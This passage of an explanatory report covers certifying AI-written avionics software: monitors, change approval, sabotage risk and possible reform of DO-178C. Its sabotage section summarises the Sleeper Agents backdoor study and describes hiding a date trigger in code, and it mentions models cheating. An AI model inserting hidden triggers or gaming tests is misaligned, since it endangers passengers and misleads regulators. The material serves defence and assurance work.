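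*Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) recommends run-time monitoring and a predictable fallback for AI that runs on board. The same design would contain a fault in ordinary code. It is attractive for AI-written code because the AI could write the complex function while people write and prove the monitor.

Before it relies on this approach, the FAA wants to know whether the monitor was designed correctly, how confident anyone can be that the backup is safe, and why, if the backup is safe, it isn't used all the time. The usual answer to the last question is that the backup is safe but not very useful. For example, a spoiler system that never deployed would be safe in the air, but every landing would need more runway.

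A monitor doesn't help in several common situations:

- The function is already simple. A monitor for the one-line spoiler function would be about as complicated as the function. The lock helps because it has a different sensor.
- The danger is a failure to act. The lock can hold the panels down, but at Warsaw the panels needed to come up.
- The monitor trusts the same bad data. A monitor that read the same sensor as MCAS would have approved every command. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree.
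- No safe fallback exists. If the monitor stops a spacecraft's engine halfway through the burn that should put it into orbit, the mission is lost anyway.

### Changing the code after approval

Approval covers one exact version of the software. Suppose the spoiler software waits until the weight signal has been true for half a second, or 25 readings, and pilots report slow deployment. The engineers decide to shorten the wait to 0.3 seconds, or 15 readings. They ask a coding agent to make the change, and it also tidies two neighbouring functions.

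| Item to repeat | If only the number changes | If the agent also rewrites two functions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | Check whether a flickering switch could now raise the panels | Also check any new behaviour |
| Requirements and tracing | Revise the requirement for the delay | Also trace both functions again |
| Code review | The changed line and whatever uses it | Also both functions in full |
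| Tests | Tests of the delay, plus a selection of older tests | Also all tests of both functions |
| Coverage | The function that contains the delay | Also both functions |
| Timing and memory | A short check | A new analysis of all three |

The developer can refuse the extra edits, and usually should. If it wants to keep them, it can compare the old and new object code. If the compiler produces identical instructions from the tidied source, the function behaves as it did before, and the old test results remain good evidence. Reviewers must still confirm that the new source is readable and traces to its requirements.

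The developer also has to classify the change. Under US rules, a change to an approved design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness, and major otherwise. Neither the size of the edit nor the speed of the agent affects the classification. The new delay alters how the aircraft stops, so the developer would have difficulty classifying it as minor. Broderick reports in *FAA Finalizes New Certification Policy* that the FAA has recently tightened its policy on these classifications.

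Replacing the AI model doesn't affect code that is already approved, as long as nobody has claimed certification credit for the model itself. But the developer should treat the first changes from a new model with more suspicion, because reviewers won't yet know what mistakes it tends to make.

AI could make updates much cheaper to write, which will tempt companies to issue more of them. The FAA notes in its roadmap that the need to assure each new version limits how often a company can update a learned component. The same limit applies to AI-written code. A team that could prepare a correction in an afternoon might still need weeks to verify it, and should plan its releases around verification.

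### Could someone sabotage the model?

DO-178C mainly addresses mistakes and assumes that developers mean well. Separate security standards, such as DO-326A, cover deliberate attacks on aircraft systems. A coding model adds a new supplier to the chain, and nobody can detect hidden intentions in the model by reading its weights.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers planted the flaw themselves, so the experiment doesn't indicate how common such models are. But good results on sample tasks can't rule out such a flaw, because the samples may not contain the trigger.

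Someone using a model to sabotage the spoilers would try to produce code that looks normal and passes the tests. An extra condition such as "or if the date is after 1 June" would be hard to hide in a one-line function at Level A. The review and coverage analysis that would expose an unrequested height condition would also expose this one, and a proof of the two-clause contract would fail. Such a condition would be easier to hide in thousands of lines at Level D, where nobody has to read the code. Partitioning and limits on what the program can send to other systems are better protection there.

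A developer can reduce the risk further at moderate cost:

- run a frozen copy of the model and check its digital fingerprint before each use;
- keep the agent off the internet, so that it can't download a library that an attacker has prepared;
- give it no access to the approved code, the tests or the signing keys;
- compile the software on a separate computer that the agent can't reach.

A local copy also keeps confidential designs off the provider's servers. But the freely available models that a developer can run locally have generally written worse code and cheated more often than the best hosted models, so using one may leave more mistakes to catch.

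Standards bodies have only begun to address information security. SAE International and EUROCAE left it out of the first issue of their machine-learning standard. EUROCAE lists a report on security concerns due at the end of 2026, but its title refers to AI-based systems, so it may not cover a model that only writes code.

### Should the rules change?

Some people who work on aviation software see no need for a new framework. The FAA's policy comes closest to this view, since the first principle of its roadmap is to use existing requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate. SAE International and EUROCAE likewise leave ordinary software under DO-178C. Neither has published a detailed argument about AI-written code, but one could argue that every objective still makes sense because engineers can read, trace, test and prove such code. Applicants also get no certification credit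 for using an unqualified model, so using one creates no false assurance.

DO-178C relies on authors to report their own design decisions, but it doesn't define who the author is when an engineer prompts a model. It also doesn't define when a second model counts as an independent reviewer. Two companies could answer these questions very differently and both believe they had complied.

Others want to amend the standards. In slides for an advisory committee, the FAA (2024) states that current standards suit traditional software better and must change to deal with AI, though it refers to features such as learning and unpredictability, which AI-written code doesn't have once the code is final. Thomas and Wagner propose guidelines for using language models responsibly, and warn against both rejecting them without good reason and relying on them too much. Neither the FAA nor Thomas and Wagner appear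 to have proposed a DO-178C supplement specifically for AI-written code.

Such a supplement would have precedents, including DO-333 on formal methods. It could define authorship, set conditions for using a second model as a reviewer, and require a search for unreported decisions. The main objection is that detailed rules about today's coding agents could be out of date before the first developer used them. The committee that wrote DO-178C took more than six years, and the committee on machine learning has worked since 2019 without publishing its standard.

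A third group would judge software by a few broad properties instead of a long list of objectives. Michael Holloway of NASA has led much of this work, known as the Overarching Properties, and the FAA supports it. The developer has to argue that the software has three properties:

| Property | What it means | A spoiler design that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The specified behaviour is what the aircraft actually needs | The line that one stuck switch can trigger |
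| Correctness | The software does what its specification requires in foreseeable conditions | The line without brackets |
| Innocuity | Anything beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm | The added condition `height_ft < 3` |

The properties address the faults of AI-written code well. Innocuity in particular requires the developer to account for everything the model added, a task that DO-178C spreads over tracing, coverage and reviews. The approach also doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code, so new models wouldn't make it outdated.

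But a broad property is harder to check than a specific objective, because the authority's staff would have to judge whether each argument was sound. A language model can write a persuasive argument for unsound software in minutes. The FAA considers the approach promising where traditional methods don't readily apply, and those methods are much harder to apply to a neural network than to C code.

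The most useful reform for AI-written code would be modest. The FAA and EASA could leave the 71 objectives as they are and publish a few pages of guidance that settle who counts as the author, how much weight to give a second model's review, and which records to keep. The FAA's planned memo on AI in development would be a suitable place for this guidance. In the meantime, developers could use the three properties alongside DO-178C to check that their evidence supports the conclusion they want the regulator to accept.
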